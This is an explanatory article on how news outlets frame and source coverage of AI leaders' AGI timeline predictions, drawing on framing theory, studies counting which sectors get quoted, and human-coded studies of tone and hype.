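# How the News Media Report on Frontier AI Companies and Their Predictions of AGI

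## What timeline claims are and what it means to frame them

Frontier AI companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models, which power products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The usual examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Their leaders often say publicly when they expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Newspapers and broadcasters report these predictions, and researchers who study the news have asked how carefully they do it.

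A few names recur in this coverage. EconoTimes' *AI Leaders Debate Whether Humans Can Keep Control of Society's Future* (2026) discusses three of them together: Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer. The best-known voices at Google DeepMind are two co-founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) lists Hassabis as the lab's chair and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, and Legg as the lab's Chief AGI Scientist. Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which sells chips and doesn't count as a frontier AI company here, but his remarks about AGI make news in the same way.

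### One claim taken apart

A timeline claim is a public statement that AGI, or a named ability short of it, will arrive by a certain date or within a certain period. A complete claim has a speaker, a predicted event, a date, a stated confidence and conditions, but most lack at least one of these. In early 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI in the traditional sense of the term. Axios' *AI's promised nirvana is always a few years off* quoted this line among predictions that AGI was imminent. Altman's statement gives no date, so strictly it is not a timeline claim, though many readers probably took it for one.

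Legg made an unusually complete claim in December 2025 on Google DeepMind's podcast, in the episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025). When the host, Hannah Fry, asked whether he still saw a 50-50 chance of AGI by 2028, he said yes and specified "minimal AGI".

The speaker is a founder and senior employee of a company trying to build AGI. The event is the creation of an artificial agent that can do at least the cognitive things people can typically do. Legg also described a test for this. Testers would first give the system many tasks on which typical human performance is known, and a single failure would rule it out. If it passed, a team with full access to its internals would spend a month or more looking for any ordinary mental task at which it still fails. If they found none, Legg would call it minimal AGI for most practical purposes.

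The date is ambiguous because "by 2028" can mean the start of that year or the end of it. Earlier in the same conversation, Legg had guessed about two years, with anything from one to five possible. Legg's confidence is 50%, so if 2028 passes without minimal AGI, that alone does not make the forecast wrong. Only a series of such forecasts could show whether events Legg gives a 50% chance happen about half the time.

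Listeners mostly have to infer the conditions behind a timeline claim. Legg named weaknesses that developers would have to fix first, such as those in learning new skills over a long period and reasoning about what is in a picture, and said that some of the fixes need new algorithms and architectures as well as more data. He saw no fundamental obstacle to any of this and expected it to happen, but he never stated it as a condition on his date.

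Legg also gave a date for "full AGI", which would cover everything human minds can do, including the feats of exceptional people, such as new theories in physics or great symphonies. He expects it three to six years after minimal AGI and within a decade. He also recalled telling the heads of Britain's Russell Group universities that "in 10 years, we're going to have it", without specifying a level of AGI or a probability. A reporter could give Legg's forecast as 2028, the early 2030s or ten years away, and quote him accurately each time.

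Definitions matter even more when reporters compare speakers. In October 2026 Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years, so in roughly 2028 or 2029, as Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reported. That sounds like Legg's date. But Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and has proposed an "Einstein Test" for it: train a system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity. Hardly any human being could pass that, so the event looks much closer to Legg's full AGI, which Legg's own arithmetic would put at about 2031 to 2034. Two colleagues who seem to agree may in fact have been several years apart. (Legg spoke ten months earlier and may have moved since. In September 2026 Legg also signed an essay with Hassabis that defines AGI in the stricter way, according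 to Constantin.)

Amodei used a different standard. In January 2025, as Kanchwala notes, he expected that in two or three years AI would be "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks", which requires more than matching people but allows exceptions. Huang, by contrast, told investors on a call in August 2026 that for many tasks AGI was already here. The Chinese outlet 新智元's *奥特曼最后一战！4个月后，交付AGI* (2026) reported that remark together with an interview, released the same day, in which Altman gave the end of 2026 as the date for AGI. Three weeks later Legg told the Financial Times that it was premature to say AGI had arrived. Huang and Legg may well hold similar views of what present systems can do, because "for many tasks" drops the generality that Legg regards as the whole point of the term. Legg often finds that people who give other dates are using a different definition, and in some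 cases he agrees with what they expect to happen.

### Frame, topic and tone

The standard account of framing comes from the political communication scholar Robert Entman. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) defines it as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more salient in a text, so as to promote a particular definition of a problem, a view of its causes, a moral judgment or a remedy. Salient means noticeable, meaningful or memorable to an audience. A frame need not include all four elements, and one sentence can include several. Entman's example is the cold war frame in American foreign news, which presented civil wars abroad as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the moral judgment, and American support for the other side as the remedy.

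What a writer leaves out matters as much as what they include. Entman illustrates this with an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When told that one programme would save 200 people for certain, 72% chose it over a gamble. When told that 400 people would die under the same programme, only 22% chose it.

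A frame is a way of presenting a topic. A journalist can frame the question of when AGI will arrive as a race between companies, a danger that governments should prepare for, or a sales pitch that investors should distrust. Each frame brings a different problem and remedy. Reese's *Prologue--Framing public life* makes a related point when it objects to studies that sort news by simple theme, because labelling an issue is already part of what a framing researcher has to explain.

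A frame is also different from tone. If one journalist welcomes AGI in 2028 and another dreads it, their articles have opposite tones, but both may take for granted that it is coming that year. Entman complained that coders often tally positive and negative messages and treat the total as the meaning of the text, without asking which messages stand out. Some researchers use the term "valence frames" for an emphasis on benefits or drawbacks, which is much closer to tone than to Entman's concept.

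The article in 新智元 includes contrary facts without changing its frame. Its headline translates as "Altman's last battle! AGI delivered in four months". The article describes a contest in which OpenAI must produce AGI before it sells shares to the public, or else reach the stock market behind a rival that is already listed, profitable and worth twice as much. Some of the reporting is quite sceptical. Nvidia had advertised a perfect score on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, and the article includes an objection from the test's creator, François Chollet, that Nvidia had solved only the public demonstration set. But the article still presents the story as a battle with a deadline. Entman distinguishes between scattering opposing facts through a text and challenging its dominant frame, and thinks that reporters who follow the usual rules of objectivity often manage only the former.

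Agenda-setting is a separate idea. It holds that heavy news coverage of a subject can lead people to think it is important, whatever their opinion of it. Some scholars treat framing as a secondary part of agenda-setting, and *Bringing Culture Back In* (Van Gorp, 2007) discusses this view when comparing the two traditions.

### Why a prediction matters before its date

Scholars in the sociology of expectations study how promises about a technology attract money, people and policy before the technology exists. They argue that a forecast can matter even if it never comes true. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026), a study of AI coverage in three American newspapers, summarises their argument that a shared expectation coordinates people who would otherwise work toward different goals, gives investors confidence and officials a justification, and steers research agendas.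 Such a prediction is "performative", meaning that it has effects in the present.

A timeline claim can be influential whether or not it is accurate. In his talk to the university heads, Legg asked every faculty to work out what AGI would mean for its own field. If a law school changes its courses as a result, the prediction has already had an effect, even if AGI takes until 2060. Company finance works the same way on a larger scale. Money that investors put in because of a predicted date stays invested when the date slips, and it may even buy the computers that bring AGI closer. Most research on news coverage bears on the influence of timeline claims rather than their accuracy.

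In everyday speech, hype means exaggeration or a promise that fails. Vicsek and colleagues define it more narrowly, requiring both hype rhetoric and rising media attention. Hype rhetoric means talk of revolutions, breakthroughs and disruption, or superlatives that raise grand expectations. The rise in attention is relative, so fifty articles a year can be enough if there were far fewer before. When the total volume is also large, they call it "massive-scale hype".

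On this definition, a single excited article is not hype, and neither are many sober ones. A claim can be part of hype and still be true. The definition excludes most predictions of catastrophe because this tradition reserves "hype" for enthusiastic expectations, though other scholars also include dystopian fears. Coverage in the three newspapers peaked in 2019 and then fell, so whether the year Vicsek and colleagues examined most closely, July 2021 to June 2022, meets the criterion of "rising" attention depends on which earlier year it is compared with.

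The Financial Times reported Altman's view that the AI revolution may matter more than the agricultural, industrial and computer revolutions combined. *A checklist of eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) gives this as an example of a comparison that reporters should not repeat without evidence.

Many journalists know hype through the consulting firm Gartner's "hype cycle", in which inflated hopes give way to a "trough of disillusionment" and then a "plateau of productivity". Scholars have criticised it as a folk theory. Researchers who followed actual technologies found several rounds of hope and disappointment, small hypes inside larger ones, and rival stories running at the same time. Rhetoric and media attention also do not always rise and fall together. AI has had "summers" and "winters", but the Gartner curve does not show that a winter must follow the present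 boom, or that a plateau must follow a winter.

### Reporting a prediction and repeating it

A prediction by the head of a major company is news, and there is nothing wrong with reporting it. Uncritical repetition means reporting it without defining its terms, stating the speaker's stake, giving the speaker's record on past predictions, or asking an independent source. Reporters can also revisit the claim when its date arrives. Few articles do all of these things or none of them, so it makes more sense to treat uncritical repetition as a matter of degree.

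Published guidance for AI reporters supports most of the checks, some more directly than others. In AI as Normal Technology's *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*, Kapoor and Narayanan explain that they compiled their checklist from more than 50 articles in major publications. A teaching handbook, *Reporting Artificial Intelligence*, reprints it. The checklist warns against unjustified claims about future progress, treating company spokespeople and researchers as neutral parties, and reusing a company's PR terms instead of explaining what a tool does. Most of its examples concern products such as grading software, not AGI. The pair's slide in CASW's *Researcher encourages journalists to understand varied risks posed by uses of AI* lists the six most frequent faults, including hyperbole, PR terms and omitted limitations, but not claims about the future.

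Defining the term is the easiest check and can fit into a very short article. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* covered Legg's two levels of AGI, both dates and the proposed test in two paragraphs. It did not mention that Legg was speaking on DeepMind's own podcast, and it quoted nobody else.

Readers need to know whether a speaker has a stake in a claim to judge how much weight to give it. Garance Burke, who wrote the Associated Press's guidance on AI, gave the Reuters Institute a list of basic questions that includes "Who's making money as a result?" An invested source, meaning someone who stands to gain from the product or prediction under discussion, may work at a university or a company. Invested sources can still be right, and company leaders are worth quoting because they know things that outsiders don't.

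A forecaster's past record matters because, as Axios observed, "in just a few years" is close enough to be tantalising but far enough away that most people will have forgotten the promise by then, so the speaker can make it again. Kanchwala did check the record, telling readers that earlier in 2026 Hassabis had said three to five years, and that other outlets give different earlier figures. Kapoor and Narayanan's checklist has no separate item for a forecaster's record or for returning to a forecast later, so those two checks follow more from the Axios argument.

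Finding an independent source is difficult. In Princeton CITP's *CITP researcher Sayash Kapoor has advice for journalists covering AI*, Abeba Birhane, an AI researcher at the Mozilla Foundation, complained that reporters "tend to just pick whatever the author or the model producer has said". Quoting a second company leader does not solve the problem. Kanchwala cited both Hassabis and Amodei, whose companies have a similar interest in the answer, but added that agreement on a number doesn't prove it right. Quoting a critic may not solve it either. Kapoor and Narayanan warn against a "skeptics" framing, in which the reporter presents critics as failing to see the technology's promise and never engages with their argument.

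These checks can't settle whether a prediction is correct, and an unchecked one may still come true. A confident dismissal doesn't settle the question either. The critic Gary Marcus called a 2025 forecast of AI's advances in mathematics "pure fantasy", but Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the forecast proved right. Kapoor and Narayanan's example of an unjustified claim about the future is a 2021 New York Times sentence in which the reporter granted that chatbots were clumsy but promised that they would "eventually become truly conversational". ChatGPT came out two months after the checklist, but the reporter had still given readers no reason to believe the prediction.

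## Counts of who is quoted in AI news

Several researchers have started by counting whom reporters quote, which is easier than reading enough coverage to judge whether reporters test what company leaders tell them. A source count is a simple form of content analysis, in which researchers code a defined sample of texts by fixed rules to count and compare features.

Researchers choose outlets and dates, search a database for articles that contain terms such as "artificial intelligence", and usually discard those that mention AI only in passing. Coders then list everyone the reporters quote or mention and assign each person to a sector, such as industry, government, universities or civil society (charities, campaign groups and unions). The researchers then calculate each sector's share of the total. In careful studies, two people code some of the same articles separately, and the researchers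 report how well they agree.

The result depends heavily on the unit. Suppose a newspaper runs four articles about AI in a week:

- A report on a new chatbot has three quotations from the maker's chief executive and none from anyone else.
- A report on the same executive's AGI prediction has two quotations from the executive and one from a university researcher.
- A story about a planned data centre has one quotation each from the executive, a councillor and a local resident.
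- A feature on chatbots in schools has two quotations from an education researcher and one from a teacher.

| What the researcher counts | Industry | Total | Industry share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different people across all four articles | 1 | 6 | 17% |
| People, once for each article they appear in | 3 | 8 | 38% |
| Quotations | 6 | 12 | 50% |
| Articles with any industry source | 3 | 4 | 75% |
| Articles with only industry sources | 1 | 4 | 25% |

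All five figures are correct. A critic of the newspaper could complain that industry sources appear in three-quarters of its AI articles, and the editor could reply that only one source in six comes from industry. The last row is the most useful for detecting uncritical repetition, because it shows how many articles quote no independent source.

Counting mentions instead of quotations also changes the result, since a reporter can mention a company without quoting anyone from it. Sorting sources by sector is difficult too, because many AI researchers hold a university post and a company job at once, and whoever does the count has to decide which sector to put them in.

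### Six British outlets in 2018

The best-known count is *An Industry-Led Debate*, a 2018 factsheet by Brennen, Nielsen and Philip Howard that covers eight months of AI reporting in six mainstream British outlets. It found that most articles took their cue from industry. Nearly 60% were about new products, announcements or initiatives, with products ranging from smartphones and running shoes to sex robots. Elon Musk, who later founded xAI, came up in 12% of articles. Silicon Republic's *Should we believe the hype?* puts the sample at 760 articles, so about 90 mentioned Musk.

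The factsheet's most repeated number, 33%, has been described in two ways. The Reuters Institute's press release, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, gives it as the share of articles "based on industry sources", mostly chief executives and other senior managers. A year later, Brennen and Nielsen, writing with two colleagues, gave it as the share of unique sources, meaning different people, and put academics at 17%. Silicon Republic also reported it that way. The second description is correct. It matches the factsheet's summary, in which a plurality of sources came from industry, and fits the press release's comparisons with academia (nearly twice as many) and government (six times as many).

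Those ratios put government at between 5% and 6%, which leaves more than 40% of sources outside all three groups. Industry was therefore the largest group but well short of a majority, so "dominated" describes the articles' topics better than their sources. But a count of unique sources gives Musk the same weight as an engineer quoted once. If executives are quoted more often than other sources, industry's share of quotations was higher than 33%.

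### Which academics reporters turn to

It would be natural to treat the 17% from universities as the independent voices. Brennen, Schulz and colleagues (2019), in *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, looked into who such people are. For Britain and the United States separately, they used Google Scholar to find the 150 most cited researchers who listed AI or a related field and had an academic email address. They then searched 34 British and 80 American news outlets for each name alongside AI terms, going back to 1980. (They dropped Alan Turing, who had hundreds of mentions but had died 65 years earlier, and one other British scholar whose data were unreliable.)

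In Britain, 20 of the remaining 149 researchers had a paid job at a for-profit company. They accounted for 15% of the group's academic citations and 56.6% of its news mentions. In the United States, 29 of the 150 researchers had such jobs, and they accounted for 19.3% of citations and 71.9% of news mentions. More than half the researchers in each country had no news mentions. Across both countries, twelve people received 64.1% of the mentions, and nine of the twelve had strong ties to industry.

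Industry researchers might be mentioned more often because they are more senior or eminent, so Brennen and colleagues used a negative binomial regression, which suits counts where most values are small and a few are very large. They estimated how much each of five characteristics multiplies a researcher's expected number of mentions, holding the other four constant. Industry affiliation multiplied expected mentions by 34.6 in Britain and 20.6 in the United States, more than any other characteristic. Years of research experience had a small positive effect, and academic citations had no statistically significant effect.

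Those two multipliers are very imprecise. The published standard errors imply 95% confidence intervals of roughly 11 to 108 for Britain and 9 to 48 for the United States. A simple comparison of averages, without the model, gives a smaller but still large gap and is safer to quote. Company-affiliated researchers averaged about eight times as many mentions as the others in Britain and about eleven times as many in the United States.

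Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, counted as an academic in the sample because his Google Scholar profile listed a university email address, though most people would call him an industry source. Mentions were concentrated in so few people that one case like this could shift the percentages noticeably. It is also unclear whether company publicity gets researchers into the news or companies hire researchers who are already famous. One British journalist complained that "every academic in the field ends up working at DeepMind".

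Brennen and colleagues also interviewed 17 British technology journalists, whose accounts help explain the concentration. Finding a new source takes time and may produce nothing usable, so reporters go back to people who answer quickly and speak well. One admitted that journalists tend to stick with a plausible speaker "for maybe too long". Some regularly wrote stories from press releases, while others firmly denied doing so. A tabloid reporter described rewriting quotations that another outlet had gathered, so a single interview can produce several mentions. A company leader's remark about AGI on a podcast can presumably spread the same way, without any of the later reporters interviewing the speaker.

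### Counts since ChatGPT

*Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) examined a sample of New York Times articles from January to March 2024. Barakat works at The Maybe, a firm that studies the politics of technology. In the sample, 67% of the people quoted and 61% of those mentioned worked in the commercial technology industry. Civil society accounted for 6% of those quoted and 3.5% of those mentioned, according to *Selective Perspectives*, Barakat's summary of the full study. Elon Musk and Sam Altman received the most coverage.

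Barakat also examined how reporters introduced people. Several articles called industry figures "AI experts", while a Berkeley professor appeared as an "outside expert". Reporters typically cast people from universities and campaign groups as sceptics or contrarians, whatever they had argued. One article cited a warning from unnamed "civil society groups and academics" that talk of competition with China could weaken regulation, but did not explain their reasoning. Kapoor and Narayanan warn about this "skeptics" framing. A tally of sectors would miss it because the critics are still counted.

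The article doesn't give the number of articles or people behind these percentages, so it is hard to tell how much they are due to chance. They cover only three months, and Musk sued OpenAI and Altman at the end of February 2024, which must have put both names into many stories. "Commercial technology" also covers far more than frontier AI companies. One of Barakat's examples is an article about a lawsuit that X, Musk's social network, brought against a group researching online hate.

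The earlier 33% and the later 67% don't show that industry's share doubled in six years. The figures come from different countries and different kinds of outlet, and the British one counts each person once across the whole sample. Changing the unit of counting can by itself double or triple a share, as the example of the four articles shows.

A larger study, *Künstliche Intelligenz im medialen Diskurs* (Grittmann, Brink and Kann, 2025), covers Germany in the year after ChatGPT's release. The researchers collected 2,217 items from nine outlets, including Der Spiegel, the Frankfurter Allgemeine and the left-wing taz, and kept only items in which AI took up at least a third of the text. They used software to count how often the names of organisations and people from business, politics, science and civil society appeared. AI companies and their mostly male representatives were the most prominent,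 and the other three groups appeared much less often. In a press release from the Otto Brenner Stiftung, *Studie zur Berichterstattung über Künstliche Intelligenz* (2025), Grittmann said that product launches, appointments, corporate decisions and market developments dominated the coverage. The foundation belongs to the metalworkers' union IG Metall, which has an interest in how AI affects work, though that hardly affects a software count of names.

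Nobody seems to have published a count, by sector, of who is quoted in AI news from 2025 or 2026. The closest is a ranking of public figures by the number of articles they appear in, published in *Dream machine* (2026), a paper on AI and the creative economy. Altman comes first with 32, Tilly Norwood, a computer-generated actress, comes second with 30, and Hassabis has four. The ranking gives no shares by sector and, according to the paper, does not measure sentiment. For more recent coverage there are only impressions. The Oxford researcher Felix Simon has noticed a tendency among reporters to accept developers' claims without serious scrutiny, according to Straight Arrow News' *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening* (July 2026). His opinion is informed and may well be right, but it doesn't show how often each sector is quoted.

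This gap matters especially for AGI predictions, because all the sector counts stop before Shane Legg's forecast of December 2025 and Altman's end-of-2026 date, and none of them isolates articles about timelines. The gap could close soon, since AI tools can now do much of the coding of articles. Columbia Journalism Review's *Toward AI-Powered Source Audits* recommends that newsrooms use these tools to check their own choice of sources.

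### Two theories of why firms lead

The communication scholar Oscar Gandy proposed one explanation in *Beyond Agenda Setting* (1982). Gathering information takes a reporter time and money. An organisation that wants coverage can reduce both by supplying press releases, briefings, demonstrations and an articulate spokesperson. Gandy called this help an "information subsidy". It saves the reporter work and gives the organisation influence over what becomes news, even if the information is accurate and no one pays a bribe.

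The journalists' own accounts fit this theory well. One of those whom Brennen and colleagues interviewed received at least one email about AI every day, and the reporter at Silicon Republic also described an inbox full of company material. Universities have press offices too, but many cannot match those of large technology companies. An AGI prediction from a chief executive is an especially cheap story, since it comes with a famous name and a ready headline, while an independent assessment of it might take days. (Companies can also offer reporters access, and some pay publishers to license their articles.)

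In a 1990 article, *Toward a Theory of Press-State Relations in the United States*, W. Lance Bennett argued that journalists "index" the range of opinion in the news to the range of opinion among powerful officials. On this theory, criticism from outside government gets into the news when officials disagree and fades when they agree, however common it is among the public. Bennett tested this on New York Times coverage of American funding for the Contra rebels in Nicaragua in the 1980s. Later work on war reporting is consistent with the theory. Columbia Journalism Review reports that the journalist Bette Dam found that nearly 70% of sources in New York Times and Associated Press coverage came from elite circles, mostly government.

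Indexing fits AI coverage only after some adjustment. Officials supplied about one source in eighteen in the British count, though they should have led it if reporters simply followed government. The theory fits better if company leaders take the place of officials, because company leaders decide what to build and when to release it. Barakat's phrase "outside experts" is consistent with this version, since it implies that the proper experts are inside the companies.

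The two theories also imply different remedies. If reporters quote fewer independent researchers because they take more effort to reach, a well-staffed service that connects the two groups should raise the researchers' share of quotes. If indexing is the problem, reporters will mostly widen the debate when insiders disagree with each other, and even then they may stay within the range of insiders' views. Existing counts can't distinguish between the theories, because both predict that industry will be quoted most. A count that followed the same outlets before and after a public split between companies might do so.

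### From being quoted to being believed

A high industry share doesn't necessarily mean that reporters accept what the industry tells them, though critics often treat it as evidence that they do. Software that counts names records a mention of business whether the coverage is critical or flattering. In the German material, these mentions include OpenAI as the company that Italy's data protection authority accused of collecting personal data unlawfully, as the subject of an American consumer-protection inquiry, and as a defendant in copyright suits by the comedian Sarah Silverman and the Authors Guild.

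Counts of quotations have the same problem. A company is the obvious source on its own product, and fairness requires reporters to ask it to respond to accusations. If nearly 60% of British AI articles were about industry news, it is not surprising that 33% of sources came from industry, and that share may even be lower than expected. A quoted prediction also counts the same whether or not the reporter goes on to rebut it. The choice of topic is a stronger ground for criticism, because reporters who wait for announcements let companies decide when AI is covered.

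Brennen and Nielsen concluded from reading the articles, not from the 33% figure, that coverage often amplified self-interested claims. They found that journalists rarely questioned whether AI was the best solution to the problem at hand.

Other research makes a simple link between sourcing and belief less likely. University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* reports that coverage in The New York Times and two newspapers in the Netherlands and Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023 was more critical than earlier writers had assumed. That period ends a few months before Barakat's begins, so the same newspaper may have been both critical of AI and heavily reliant on industry sources. Vicsek and colleagues found that the tone in three American dailies was cautious overall, but more positive where only developers or vendors discussed their own tools. This suggests that whether an article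 includes anyone else may matter more than how often it quotes the company.

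## Human-coded studies of tone and hype

Deciding whether an article is enthusiastic, worried or exaggerated takes much more judgement than counting its sources. Researchers who study tone therefore train several people to read articles by the same rules and test whether they apply them consistently. Most studies of coverage before ChatGPT found it positive, but the most detailed recent one found only slightly more positive articles than negative ones in three leading American newspapers. Its coders also found very little hype and a fair amount of disappointment.

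### From codebook to result

In that study, Vicsek and colleagues examined whether The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal hyped AI or expressed disappointment in it. They searched the news database ProQuest for articles with AI as a main subject, published between 1 July 2021 and 30 June 2022, and kept the 208 that discussed AI in the headline or first paragraph.

The next step in a content analysis is to write a codebook, which tells coders what to record about each article, the possible answers and how to settle borderline cases. The codebook for this study had 40 variables. Coders recorded which benefits and costs an article mentioned and which it stressed, whom the reporter cited, and whether the text dealt mainly with the past, present or future. They also recorded hype rhetoric and its opposite, disappointment rhetoric, in which a writer points out that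 AI has fallen short of earlier expectations.

Coders recorded a benefit whether the writer presented it as possible or certain, unless the article called it unlikely. Under that rule, "AI may one day help to cure cancer" and "AI will cure cancer by 2030" both count as a medical benefit. The rule is reasonable for measuring tone, but it discards the date and the stated confidence, which make a timeline claim worth checking.

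Three graduate students did the coding. They learned the scheme, practised on examples with one of the researchers, and then coded a subset of the articles so that the researchers could measure how closely the students agreed. When agreement is poor, researchers normally rewrite the unclear rules, train the coders again and repeat the test. Once agreement is good enough, the coders can divide up the remaining articles, because it should no longer matter much who codes which.

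### Why 90% agreement can be poor

The obvious measure of agreement is the percentage of articles to which two coders give the same label. It is misleading when the feature is rare, because coders who hardly ever see hype will agree most of the time whatever their skill. Krippendorff's alpha, which the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff devised, corrects for this:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

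Expected disagreement is how often labels would differ if they were paired at random. Alpha is 1 when coders agree perfectly and 0 when they do no better than chance.

Suppose two coders read the same 20 articles. They agree that 17 are "no hype" and one is "hype", but disagree about the other two. They therefore agree on 18 of 20, or 90%, so the observed disagreement is 0.10.

To find the expected disagreement, put all 40 labels into one pool. The 17 articles supply 34 "no hype" labels, the agreed hype article supplies two "hype" labels, and each disputed article supplies one of each. The pool therefore has 36 "no hype" labels and 4 "hype" labels. If someone draws two labels at random without putting the first back, the chance that they differ is

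2 × (36/40) × (4/39) ≈ 0.185

Alpha is then 1 − 0.10/0.185, or about 0.46. Krippendorff usually advises relying on variables that reach 0.80 and drawing only tentative conclusions from those between 0.667 and 0.80, so these coders would need more training. Alpha is low because the coders agreed on only one of the three articles in which at least one of them saw hype. If they had agreed that nine articles contained hype and nine did not, and disagreed about the other two, they would still have agreed 90% of the time, but alpha would have been about 0.81.

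Vicsek and colleagues report that alpha was generally above 0.80, a good level. They don't give a separate figure for hype rhetoric, which was rare in their sample. Percent agreement can be high for a rare variable even when coders agree poorly on where it appears. Alpha can't show whether a definition is sensible, since well-trained coders can apply a bad one consistently. Vicsek and colleagues have published their coding scheme and data.

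### Three American newspapers before ChatGPT

Benefits dominated in 46% of the articles, drawbacks in 37%, and neither in the rest. This balance varied a great deal by newspaper and by the kind of source in the article.

| Articles | Mostly costs | Neither | Mostly benefits | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post | 50% | 21% | 29% | 48 |
| The New York Times | 43% | 18% | 38% | 60 |
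| The Wall Street Journal | 27% | 15% | 58% | 100 |
| Only invested sources | 21% | 8% | 71% | 52 |
| Invested and other sources | 32% | 22% | 46% | 115 |
| No invested source | 71% | 17% | 12% | 41 |
| All articles | 37% | 17% | 46% | 208 |

The Journal supplied almost half the sample and was by far the most favourable of the three newspapers. If each counted equally, benefits would dominate in about 42% of articles and costs in 40%. So the overall lead for positive coverage mostly reflects how much the Journal publishes about AI.

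An article can be positive without containing hype. Most articles had neither hype nor disappointment rhetoric, and disappointment was the more common of the two. Some articles were mainly about disappointment. In a 2021 article about Watson, IBM's AI system, The New York Times wrote that "the grand visions of the past are gone". When hype appeared, it was usually a sentence or two from someone in industry with an interest in the product. The Washington Post was the most critical overall, but it ran more hype sentences and more statements of extreme fear than the Times or the Journal. The Journal's coverage was favourable, but it also published whole articles attacking AI hype.

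Reporters mostly mentioned practical drawbacks. Just over half the articles (53%) described shortcomings of the technology, and about a quarter raised bias or inequality. Only five of the 208 articles mentioned a fear of massive job losses, and a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence.

The terms "artificial general intelligence" and "superintelligence" hardly appeared, and writers who used them tended to criticise them as unrealistic. With so few examples, the study is weak evidence on how reporters treat AGI predictions. The closest related finding is that 41% of the articles compared AI's present with its future. The great majority of these comparisons were at least partly optimistic. Articles that cited only invested sources were almost four times as likely to describe a brighter future as articles that cited only other people. Of the articles that discussed only the present,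 48% were negative and 39% were positive.

Vicsek and colleagues published their study in January 2026, but the newest articles they coded are from June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Coverage surged in 2023, and they expect that its content changed too. In particular, they think "doomsday hype", which combines very high expectations of AI's abilities with warnings of catastrophe, has grown since 2021 and 2022, when they saw little of it. Their percentages are therefore not evidence of how newspapers handled the forecasts that Altman, Amodei or Legg made in 2025 and 2026.

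### The gap between invested and other sources

The largest difference in the study is between articles that cited only invested sources and articles that cited no invested sources. Of the 52 articles in the first group, 37 (71%) were mainly positive, compared with 5 of the 41 (12%) in the second.

With groups this small, chance could account for some of it. The standard error of a difference between two proportions is

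√(0.712 × 0.288/52 + 0.122 × 0.878/41) ≈ 0.081

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 16 points and a rough 95% interval of 43 to 75 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation for a gap this large. The interval is only a guide because it treats these articles as a random sample from a larger body of similar coverage, when they are all the articles that met the criteria in one year.

It is much less clear that the sources caused the tone, because an article's topic influences both. A reporter who covers the launch of a medical scanner will call its maker, and the story will probably be about what the scanner can do. A reporter who covers a wrongful arrest after a face-recognition error will call lawyers and campaigners, but the story would be negative whichever sources the reporter chose. Reporters may also look for sources who share their existing views.

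The group with no invested source also includes articles that cited nobody, which would cover any opinion piece that argues a case without quoting anyone. The sample did include opinion pieces, among them one in The Washington Post by Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, former co-leads of Google's ethical AI team, that urged scientists and the media to cool the "fever-pitch hype". If many of the 41 articles were opinion pieces that cited nobody, part of the gap reflects a difference between columnists and reporters.

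Differences between newspapers can't explain the whole gap. If only the newspaper mattered, the positive share in any group of articles should fall between the Post's 29% and the Journal's 58%, so two groups could differ by at most 29 points. The actual gap is twice as large. Differences in topic are harder to rule out. It would be fairer to take many articles about the same announcement and compare those that quote an outsider with those that don't, though even then the more sceptical reporters might be the ones who look for outsiders.

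Eleven of the 52 articles that cited only invested sources were still mainly negative, and a close reading by the researchers found that the journalists had added their own criticism. This was most common at The New York Times, where 38% of the articles citing only invested sources stressed costs, compared with 7% at the Journal. This may be why Corvinus University of Budapest's *Media hype or scepticism shapes AI's future as much as the technology* (2026), a press summary of the study, calls the Times the most critical of the three newspapers, although the Post had the most critical overall tone.

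Articles that cited an expert without company ties were only somewhat less positive than articles that cited someone from a company. Benefits dominated in 43% of the first group and 51% of the second, though the groups overlap because many articles cited both. Vicsek and colleagues explain that university researchers are often describing systems they built themselves and may also be hoping for funding. For a reporter who wants an independent view of a prediction, a source's stake in it matters more than whether they work at a university. Articles that cited people in other roles were much more negative. Costs dominated in 18 of the 32 articles that cited a former company employee, 22 of the 35 that cited a politician or official, and seven of the eight that cited an activist.

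### Newspapers in three countries

João Magalhães of the University of Manchester and Rik Smit of the University of Groningen conducted the three-country study that found coverage more critical than earlier writers had assumed. They examined The New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil up to September 2023, ten months after ChatGPT's release. The journalists were fascinated by systems like ChatGPT but also wrote about tension and uncertainty. Writers in all three newspapers compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change. Magalhães and Smit call this "mediated technological drama", a story in which governments, companies, experts and citizens struggle for power and the journalists become actors too.

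Magalhães says the study "doesn't exactly let journalists off the hook". The same journalists tended to write as if AI's impact were unavoidable and only its course were undecided, which the researchers call "open-ended technological inevitability". In the University of Manchester's summary, Magalhães argues that this served the interests of large technology companies, and that journalists should have given more space to people who want to resist the technology outright.

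A journalist who assumes AGI is coming has little left to ask except when, and company leaders are happy to answer that. If the resulting article is fearful, someone coding it for costs and benefits would record it as negative, and might well count it as evidence that the press is critical, even though the journalist never questioned whether AGI is coming.

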